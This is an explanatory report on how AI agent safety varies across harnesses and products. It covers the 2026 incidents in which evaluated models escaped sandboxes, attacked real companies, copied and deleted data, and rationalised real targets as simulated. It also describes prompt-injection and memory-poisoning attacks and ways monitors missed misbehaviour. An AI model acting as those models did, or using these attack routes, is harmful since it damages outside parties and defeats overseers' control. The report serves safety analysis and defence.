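A model's actions as an agent can change between products as much as its answers do. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and on 77.0% in Codex. It completed about 96% of the matching harmless tasks in both, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap. Bai and colleagues found a similar spread for the earlier GLM-5.2. Attacks on it succeeded 12.6% of the time in Nanobot and 54.7% in OpenClaw, although it completed more than 90% of users' tasks in both.

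### Where the harness made little difference, or helped

Gringras found that two of the three scaffolds, step-by-step reasoning and the critic, each lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the two-point margin set in advance as too small to matter. The third, splitting the question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points.

The result for step-by-step reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems. That scaffold called the model a second time only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs. The other runs were close to a direct call with extra instructions. The scaffolds were also Gringras's own simple versions, with no web access or outside services, so they provide little evidence about a product such as Claude Code.

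Lee and colleagues also found cases with no change or an improvement. One harness, STELLA, did not raise the rate of harmful help on plain requests for any of the four models, and none of the five harnesses raised it for GPT-6-Luna. Another harness, CACTUS, cut the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%. It also made all four models more resistant to requests in the past tense, but it made GPT-5.5 far easier to attack adaptively, so whether a harness helps can depend on the attack.

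Among the coding agents, some models were fairly stable:

| Model | Lowest share of tasks with harm | Highest share of tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% (OpenCode) | 63.6% (Codex) |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.5% (OpenCode) | 43.6% (Codex) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) |
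| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.4% (OpenCode) | 97.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) |

Opus 4.8 did best in Claude Code, its developer's harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol did worst in Codex, OpenAI's harness. These results don't measure Codex as OpenAI ships it, because Feng and colleagues turned off its approvals and built-in sandbox. They also skipped Claude Code's permission checks. All the agents ran inside containers, but the tests measured what the models did when the harness left them free to act.

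Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models, because these models were more likely to cause harm on a task in one harness and avoid it in another. The pattern is less clear in the overall harm rates. The small Qwen3.5-4B's rate varies by about eight points between its best and worst harness, and Opus 4.8's varies by a similar amount. Qwen3.5-4B also caused harm on nearly every task in every harness, which left little room for the harness to make a difference. The finding may therefore partly reflect how unsafe the weaker models already were.

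### Whether safety rankings carry over

Bai and colleagues' results for the four models they tested in every harness suggest that a buyer can only partly rely on the safest model in one harness being the safest in another. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
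| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

MiniMax M3 was the safest model in two of the three harnesses, and GLM-5.2 was the safest in the third. Kimi K2.6 was the least safe in all three, though it nearly tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Hermes. All four models were safer in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, so some of the effect seems to come from the harness itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improvement may come partly from getting less done, since it completed 80% of the users' tasks in Nanobot and 94.5% in OpenClaw.

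In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 47.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model ran in any other product, so these figures can't show whether either would behave the same way elsewhere.

The coding tests showed a sharper reversal. In Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Codex, GLM-5.3 caused harm on 77.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%. A company that chose GLM-5.3 for its Mini-SWE-agent results and then ran it in Codex with these settings would have picked the model that caused harm more often.

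Gringras found that a scaffold's average effect across models can hide opposite changes in individual models. When a scaffold split up the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of safe answers fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Someone who uses Opus couldn't learn about that drop from the average alone.

### Which part of the harness is responsible

None of the four studies fully separates the effects of a harness's instructions, tools, memory and repeated calls to the model, so a developer can't yet learn from them which part to fix.

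Lee and colleagues tried removing some parts of the harnesses. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time in the complete STELLA harness, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. In Biomni, removing the tools raised the rate from 56% to 60%. The tools and memory therefore don't seem to explain most of the jump from 2%. The remaining possible causes are the instructions, the added context and the repeated calls. But removing one part often requires changing others. STELLA, for example, needs its code interpreter to produce a final answer, so the researchers had to leave it in.

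Gringras came closest to an explanation. The scaffold that splits up questions usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing on the parts, so the model answered an open question instead. In a separate test, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved the safety score by roughly 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods. Some of the apparent change in behavior may therefore come from how it was measured, and a developer who compares a chat test with an agent test could easily mistake a difference in measurement for a difference in behavior.

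Instructions to persist are another likely cause. Codex's standing instructions tell the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, whereas Mini-SWE-agent's and Pi's contain nothing similar. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. But it reasoned that asking "isn't really an option" because the approval setting was `never` and it had instructions to work autonomously, so it published the change. In another run with the same model and harness, the model interpreted the instruction as telling it to finish tasks, not to set aside its judgement, and stopped.

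That run is a second reason to be careful with Codex's `never` setting, because the model also reads the setting and may take it as a reason to go ahead. One example can't show how often this happens, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rates in Codex and Mini-SWE-agent differ by only about three points.

Recognising a danger doesn't guarantee a model will avoid it. In the OpenClaw harness, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified the security risk in 92% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 55%. Bai and colleagues suggest that harnesses differ in how they show a message's source and who authorised it. In one case, GLM-5.2 released credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot. The researchers say such comparisons don't establish a cause.

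### Internal testing as a setting with fewer safeguards

Before a release, developers also test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and they deliberately remove some protections so that refusals and blocks don't hide what it can do. The model may have the same weights as the one in a product, but it has a different harness, different instructions and fewer checks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such testing is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI found that theirs had not been.

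OpenAI's incident took place in July during internal tests on 898 hacking exercises. The main model was an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke out and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained access to credentials and limited internal data. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

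The tests lacked several protections that surround GPT models in products. The agents had neither the production system prompt nor the automatic reviewer that Codex offers, and OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work. According to OpenAI's first disclosure, the models also ran with reduced refusals. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not do so in these tests.

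The exercises themselves probably made misconduct more likely. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the risk of misconduct rose with the amount of reasoning. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol would have different instructions, more checks and less time to look for a way around an obstacle.

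Anthropic's four incidents have a different cause. All took place in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models had their normal safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions.

| Model | Outcome |
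|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outsiders' systems after it tried and failed to abandon the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs, copying user data and deleting records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' systems, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |

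OpenAI's sandbox failed under attack, so better isolation might have held. This is evidence that capable agents can defeat a sandbox that its developer had tested. Anthropic's environment had no working network limit, a mistake someone could have found by checking the connection before the exercise began. That case is evidence of how a model may act when it wrongly believes, or claims to believe, that a limit exists, but not of how strong Anthropic's sandboxes are.

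In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, which again ran without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic changed its mind about how much of Claude's behavior the setting explains. In July it called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it retracted that claim as too strong and described two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that its targets were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

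The later assessment rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

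The missing safeguards made the models' behaviour possible but don't fully explain it. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But in its own simulations of ordinary programming and data work, some models showed a related tendency. When a task was impossible without testing or breaking the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

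### Replaying the incidents with product safeguards

Both companies later asked whether the protections in their products would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its exercise. OpenAI writes that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

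This is the strongest claim from either company that the product around a model improves its conduct. Lee and colleagues' results point the other way, plausibly because the scientific harnesses are designed to make a model better at chemistry, while OpenAI's production prompts tell agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

The figure is uncertain, though. OpenAI's technical report credits the production Codex harness instead of ChatGPT's, and it calls the experiments preliminary. It is unclear whether OpenAI tested both products or used two names for one set-up. OpenAI published the ratio without the underlying rates, and "can fall" may describe the best case. It also changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the test doesn't show which change helped. Even a hundredfold fall leaves some risk. If half of all runs went wrong before, one in 200 would still go wrong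 afterwards, and developers may run such exercises thousands of times.

OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer on records from the incident. In each run it tested, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

Anthropic replayed its first three incidents, but not the one with the early Opus 4.6, through two product safeguards. Its cyber classifiers, which ship with models such as Fable 5, would have blocked all three. They reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise, so they would have stopped the test before Claude did anything. That is good protection against a customer who asks for an attack, but it is weaker evidence of whether the classifiers would detect Claude going too far during legitimate work.

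Anthropic therefore also tested the classifiers on Claude's actions alone. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before Claude reached the internet, and one flag is enough to end a session.

The second safeguard was Claude Code's automatic review, which would have stopped two of the three:

| Incident | Actions that automatic review would have denied | Anthropic's judgement |
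|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have stopped the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would probably have prevented the harm |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would mostly have failed |

The research model's rate may be low because its run looked like a normal hacking exercise, and the reviewer has instructions not to block those.

The two safeguards also cover different sets of products. The cyber classifiers come with Anthropic's generally released models, so they should also cover a bookkeeping app that calls Claude through the API. Automatic review is part of products such as Claude Code, so the app wouldn't have it unless its maker built something similar. Some outside partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, so models can run with fewer protections outside internal tests too.

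### Why hindsight tests can mislead

A replay feeds a safeguard a fixed record of what the model did. In a real session, the safeguard would have blocked the model's first action, and the model would then have done something else. Anthropic tried to account for this by letting the models continue for a while after a block. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. Anthropic ran too few of these tests to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

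Anthropic's confidence in automatic review also depends on a person being present. Claude Code normally turns to the user after repeated denials, so Anthropic considers it unlikely that the attacks could have continued unnoticed. But these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and people leave jobs that long unattended. Claude Code now lets unattended runs continue after a block, so an attack might go unnoticed until the run ends.

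A safeguard can also look better in hindsight because the people testing it already know what to look for. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred while investigating the incident, so this result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a different one.

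One of Anthropic's own monitors, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from Claude Code's automatic reviewer.

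Replays with newer models have similar limits. Anthropic inserted Opus 5 into the old runs just before a harmful step and let it take one turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 run but almost always went ahead in the research model's run. Each time, it was continuing another model's work, which it might never have begun itself. The difference in results also suggests that a single replay is a poor guide to how a model will act elsewhere, even within one harness.

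Simulations built from scratch avoid that problem, but models can recognize that they are fake. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. In every such run, the model had correctly said that some or all of its surroundings were fake. The exercise therefore doesn't show what either model would have done if it had been convinced that real people would suffer.

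### Milder cases and later changes

In October 2026, Anthropic reported less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam.

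Some of these cases came from Anthropic's everyday internal use, so hacking exercises can't explain them all. They also didn't require an especially capable model. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model line, and submitting a form on a public website requires no hacking skill.

Both companies have since given their internal testing protections closer to those of their products, and in some respects stronger ones. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network limits. High-risk work can't have direct or indirect access to the live internet, apart from a cached service for specific needs. OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that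 an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

Anthropic added a classifier that monitors its internal tests as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and, after the October cases, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

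Outside organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards now have rules too. They should check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. The prompt should state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Claude had dismissed the real internet as a simulation partly because of a false claim of this kind. An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

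Anthropic is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than these.

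## Does the weakest product set the real risk?

Anthropic's planned controls on its own staff reflect a common worry in security that strong protections on most copies of a model may do little to reduce risk if people can also run it somewhere with weak ones. For products, this would mean that the weakest product sets the real risk, however well the developer contains the others.

The weakest product sets the real risk only if three conditions hold: whoever causes the harm can choose which product to go through, the weakest product gives enough access to do the harm, and safeguards on the other products don't protect it. Then an attacker who wants the invoice owner's bank statements can ignore the container around the chat app and attack the signed-in browser instead. How well the conditions hold depends on whether the harm comes from a user, an outsider or the model itself.

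### The weakest link in economics

The economist Hirshleifer (1983) gave the weakest link an exact meaning in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a study of public goods, whose benefits a whole community shares. If each member looks after one link of a chain, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, whereas only the largest matters if a single success is enough for the whole community. Others had usually assumed that the amount was the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the paper gives the weakest-link rule as *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is what member *i* contributes and *X* is what the community gets.

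Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's walls. The city's safety might depend on its builders' total work. But if attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

In Varian's weakest-link case, a system is only as reliable as its least careful contributor, so nobody gains by doing more than that contributor does. The one with the least to gain from safety, relative to its cost, therefore sets the standard for everyone. When contributors' costs differ, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because a newcomer may do even less. A company with many products can avoid some of this by requiring all its teams to meet one standard. This is harder with API customers, who build their own harnesses and may not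 bear the full cost of a failure.

Unlike a city wall, the products protect partly different things. An attacker who gets over the wall anywhere reaches the same city, but someone who hijacks a user's browser agent gets the signed-in accounts and not necessarily the files on the computer. The weakest-link rule therefore applies to products only to the extent that they give access to the same things.

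### Who can choose the surface

Malicious users can choose the product with the weakest safeguards. Someone whose request Claude refuses in the chat app can send it through the API, where Opus 5 without a system prompt handled harmful requests less well in Anthropic's tests. Switching takes little effort, though it is unclear how many people do it for this reason. Careless users pick a product to get some work done, without looking for the one where a mistake would do the most damage.

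Outside attackers often have less choice of product than the claim assumes. A criminal can send the owner a malicious invoice, but the owner decides whether Claude reads it in the chat app, the browser or a terminal. An attacker who wants one person's data can only try the products that person uses.

Some new features give the attacker more of that choice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), since August Plus and Pro users have been able to set up tasks in ChatGPT Work that start when a Gmail message arrives, a Slack channel receives a message or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. If the owner sets up such a task for new invoices, anyone who sends an invoice also starts the agent. Actions that need approval still wait for the owner.

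Attackers can also change their methods over time. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply (Böhme and Moore, 2010). The banks had expected some of this change, but not how quickly criminals would move. Similarly, a developer that secured its browser agent might see more attacks on its command-line tool, even if no single attacker could choose which product a victim used.

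A model generally works wherever a developer or user puts it. In the 2026 testing incidents, the developers had placed the models in settings with fewer safeguards, and the models had not sought those settings out. But within a session, a model can choose among the available routes. If it can't send a report through a connector, it might try the browser, so the least restricted tool in the session can matter more than the product's strictest limit.

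A model with harmful aims could exploit a weak product without choosing where it runs, by behaving well where it was closely contained and waiting until someone ran it elsewhere. To do so, it would have to recognise which product it was in. Anthropic says Claude ran in the original Cowork "with no awareness it was sandboxed", but a model can often infer much about its setting from its instructions and list of tools. A model can also make ordinary mistakes in any product without following such a strategy.

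### Whether the weakest surface gives enough access

Some misuse doesn't require the model to have access to tools or files. Instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous in a chat window and in an API reply. For this kind of misuse, the product where the model is most likely to comply matters more than any sandbox.

Harmful actions require access, and the most weakly contained product may have very little. Suppose a company builds an API application with no sandbox, approval step or monitoring, but its only tool looks up the weather. A hijacker could make it give a wrong forecast. A sandboxed coding agent is far better contained, yet someone who hijacks it might still damage a week's work. Anthropic applies this reasoning when it writes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that can change a live system.

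This objection defeats the simplest version of the claim, in which "weakest" means "least contained". But the objection holds only while access stays low, and access tends to grow. Connecting Gmail to the chat app leaves its container unchanged but greatly increases the damage a hijacked session could do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a browser agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it helps users with more of their work. A developer therefore has to reassess a weakly contained product whenever someone gives it a new tool.

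Access also has to be worth something to the attacker. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that a stolen bank password doesn't directly give a thief money, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. To keep the money, the thief needs a "mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits thefts more than the supply of passwords does. An attacker who uses an agent to get its owner's bank statements may likewise be several difficult steps away from a profit.

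That argument is weaker for attackers who don't want money. A stalker who reads someone's email, or a vandal who deletes a company's files, has already succeeded.

### Whether safeguards elsewhere help

Hoepman argues in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that well-designed security isn't a chain. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock on a house may still have to deal with an alarm. Similarly, a model keeps its training in every product, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers cover its generally released models. If the owner's bank phones to confirm payments to new recipients, that check works whichever product the agent used.

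Other safeguards protect only one product. The container on Anthropic's servers, for example, doesn't protect a session in the owner's terminal. Hoepman's point is therefore a good reason to count every layer that protects a product, but counting them doesn't make up for the layers that product lacks.

Detecting an attack on one product can help protect the others. In Hoepman's example, the operator of a payment-card system notices a forged card and adds its number to a blacklist, so criminals can use it only for a short time. If Anthropic detected a malicious web page through its browser extension, it could block the page in its other products. This limits repeated attacks, but it doesn't help the first victim or undo permanent harm.

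### Attacks and accidents add up differently

A surface's residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all its safeguards. Let *p* be the chance that a session on the surface fails, *d* the damage from a failure and *n* the number of sessions in some period. The expected damage from one session is *p* × *d*.

An attacker who can choose any surface and wants to do as much damage as possible with one attempt will pick the surface where *p* × *d* is largest. The developer's exposure to this attacker is therefore max(*p* × *d*). Accidents can happen on every surface, so their expected harm is the sum of *n* × *p* × *d* over all surfaces.

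The following numbers are invented, and the damage is in arbitrary units:

| Surface | Sessions (*n*) | Chance of failure (*p*) | Damage (*d*) | Per session (*p* × *d*) | Total (*n* × *p* × *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Browser | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.002 | 200 |
| Command line | 200,000 | 0.00002 | 50 | 0.001 | 200 |
| API | 500,000 | 0.00001 | 30 | 0.0003 | 150 |

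The attacker's best option is the browser, where expected damage per session is 0.002. If the developer cuts the browser's chance of failure tenfold, that figure drops to 0.0002, and the attacker moves to the command line, at 0.001. This halves the damage the attacker can expect per session. Total expected harm from accidents falls by only about a third, from 551 to 371, because the command line and API remain as risky as before.

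If the developer had made the same tenfold improvement to the command line instead, accidents would have fallen just as much, but the attacker could still have used the browser. Improving the API tenfold would have cut accidents by about a quarter without affecting the attacker's best option, so a developer who looked only at the weakest surface would never make that improvement.

The example simplifies by using the same *p* for attacks and accidents, though attackers work to make failures more likely and can try more than once. After 1,000 independent attempts on each surface, the browser is still the better target. After about 22,000, the command line becomes the better target, because at least one success is then fairly likely on either surface and the command line's damage is greater. So the surface that fails most easily is not always the best target for a patient attacker.

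Each attempt also costs the attacker something. Under Herley's condition, the average gain from a financially motivated attack, counting failures as well as successes, must exceed the average cost. Suppose that each attempt costs 0.0015 units and that the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. In the original example, only the browser is worth attacking. After the tenfold improvement, no surface is, so fixing the weakest surface would protect all of them from a rational thief. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the defender can likewise end up doing just enough to make an attack not worth the effort.

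The weakest-link rule may not apply to attacks on large numbers of people. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) observe that most internet users seem to escape harm each year, although most have some weakness. They argue that this is because a mass attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it reaches, so the attacker faces the combined effort of all the defenders, not just the weakest one. If a malicious web page reaches agents in several products, good protection in any of them reduces what the attacker earns.

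Finding profitable victims is also hard. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must therefore find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else.

AI agents may weaken this argument. Herley says attacks that require research on each victim don't scale, because their cost grows with the number of victims. A hijacked agent could do that research by searching the victim's mailbox for something valuable. More attacks might then be profitable, although the attacker would still have to turn what the agent found into money. Herley accepts that the traditional rule of defending against every attack would apply if an attack cost nothing or the gain were unlimited, but argues that neither is ever quite true.

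A developer may not know which product is weakest, particularly when the published tests of different products aren't comparable. Böhme and Moore modelled a defender who faces 25 possible threats and is unsure which is cheapest for the attacker. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to choose all protections at the start protected against 12 threats and suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add protections later began with nine and suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but got a better return on security spending (52.8% compared with 31.2%).

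So it can be rational to wait until an attack shows which link is weakest. But the model includes only the defender's own costs, and when an agent fails, the developer's customers may bear most of the loss. The model also assumes that the defender survives each attack and can learn from it, so it is a poor guide to irreversible harms.

### When surfaces aren't independent

The calculation so far assumes that a failure on one surface stays there. Suppose instead that a failure in chat has a 10% chance of reaching the command line, perhaps because the chat app saves a malicious file that Claude Code later opens. The expected damage from a chat failure is then chat's own damage plus a tenth of the command line's, or 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6. A developer who counted only the damage inside chat's container would underestimate its risk by a factor of six.

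In this example, the link adds only 5 units to the total of 551, because chat fails so rarely. The same 10% link from the browser to the command line would raise the browser's effective damage from 20 to 25 and add 50 units. Links are therefore most dangerous when they start from a surface that fails often.

A link can also give an attacker an easier way into a well-protected surface. The browser fails five times as often as the command line here. If more than one in five browser failures spread to the command line, an attacker who wanted the files on the computer would succeed more often by starting with the browser than by attacking the command line directly, so the command line's safety would depend largely on the browser's.

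### Persistent memory

Memory is the most direct link between some products. Claude's memory began to work across chat and cloud sessions of Cowork on 25 August 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that what Claude learns in either product is available in the other. Memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max users, who can read, edit and delete what Claude has stored. On Team and Enterprise plans, it is off by default, and individuals can turn it on if an administrator allows it.

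A poisoned memory can look like an ordinary fact rather than an instruction. Suppose the owner uploads an invoice to chat that contains a false note saying the bookkeeper has a new email address, and Claude remembers it. Weeks later, the owner asks Cowork to send the bookkeeper a summary of the accounts. A safeguard that scans that session's documents for prompt injection would find nothing, because the only malicious content is the remembered address.

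The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that Claude Code isn't included in the shared memory. The shared memory therefore doesn't provide a route from chat to the owner's terminal.

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies designed to make assistants remember the company favourably. Most were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses looking for publicity. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their success varied between assistants and over time, so its figures don't show how many memories were changed.

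In simulations for *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants store false memories about the user. The success rate reached 99.8% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing only 15 of 200 memories intended to influence an agent's later actions.

The second half of that experiment is closer to a failure that moves between products. The researchers removed the malicious document, started a new session and, for some tests, gave the memory to an agent with tools in a separate environment. When the agent retrieved the false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers tested the two halves separately, so these percentages aren't the chance that one document leads to a harmful action. They also refined the hidden text over many rounds,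 which is more effort than a casual attacker would make.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through longer sequences of tasks, using five memory systems. The tasks covered office work, travel, banking and Slack. Ordinary attack text affected 8% to 21% of later tasks in the same area, and text refined for each memory system affected 9% to 46%.

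When one memory served all four areas, the poison also affected tasks outside its own area in four of the five systems, though less often. This setup is a reasonable model of two products that share a memory, but it isn't a test of any company's product. The effect was weaker still in memories that already held about 50 ordinary conversations, where the poison reached at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system. Someone who uses an assistant heavily may therefore be safer than a new user. But in one of the systems with these fuller memories, 45% of the task sequences included at least one successful attack, so a low rate per task can add up for a single user.

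An attack that starts in one product can leave text in the model's memory that remains after the user leaves that product. The security company LayerX found that a malicious site could write to ChatGPT's memory through OpenAI's Atlas browser, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas susceptible to Tainted Memories exploit*. The planted text could survive restarts and carry over to another device. In an article collected by the AI Incident Database, LayerX's chief executive warned that such memories "travel with the user" and contaminate later work, including requests for code.

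Hale (2026) reported the later closure of Atlas in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. The closure wouldn't necessarily have removed an entry already planted in memory, because the memory was tied to the user and not the device.

### Shared files

Coding agents also keep a simpler kind of memory in text files that they read at the start of a session. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` and Codex reads `AGENTS.md`. The files usually hold a project's conventions, and people copy them from one another or store them with shared code. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it hard, in early attempts, to make either agent overwrite these files by showing it malicious outside content. They then tested what happened when harmful instructions were already in the memory files, or in other files that the memory files instructed the agent to read.

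One instruction told the agent to install an old software package with known security flaws. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in all ten trials, Opus 4.7 in nine and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it didn't recognise the danger either. In one case it copied the instruction into `AGENTS.md`, the file that Codex trusts most.

Another instruction would have exposed the user's private login key. Opus 4.7 refused it every time, but in the multi-session trials that repeated this attack, it always left the instruction in the file. Haiku 4.5 obeyed the same instruction in eight of ten single-session trials. If the user's main agent refuses an instruction but leaves it in the file, a cheaper model in another product may therefore still follow it when someone opens the same folder there.

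Anthropic says a prompt injection could persist in places such as product memory, `CLAUDE.md` files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, and reload each time an agent starts. It expects checks at the start of a session to become more common. Material in a workplace chat can also spread, like the February prompt that Anthropic's staff shared on Slack.

### Accounts and products that operate other products

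Some links exist because several surfaces use the same account. The chat app may be able to reach the owner's Gmail through a connector, the browser agent through a cookie, and a bookkeeping app through the app maker's credentials. Blocking the chat connector from sending email closes only one of these routes, so an attacker who wants to send mail as the owner can still try the others. The city wall is a good comparison here because every route leads to the same mailbox.

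Email can also spread an attack to another person's account. If a hijacked browser agent emails one of the user's colleagues, and that colleague has a ChatGPT task that runs whenever a new email arrives, the message could start a second agent. How far the attack got would then depend on the colleague's approval settings.

Products can also operate one another directly, as when a cloud Cowork session uses the owner's files and browser through the Claude desktop app. The session's blast radius then extends beyond its own sandbox. Anthropic limits this link by checking each request for a local tool against the user's permissions before the tool runs. On company-managed computers, administrators can also turn off local connectors, so that cloud sessions can use only the desktop app's file tools.

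Anthropic gave Cowork its own browser on 26 August 2026, according to the company's blog, so tasks on public sites may no longer need the browser where the owner is signed in. The documentation shows that these links between products exist, but not that an attack has passed through them.

Passing work between agents can also make malicious text seem more trustworthy. A developer might have one agent read an untrusted web page and give another only a short list of facts, which can filter out an attack. But Anthropic warns that if the second agent trusts the first more than it would trust the page, an attacker who fools the first agent gains influence over the second. The same problem could occur when one product passes results to another.

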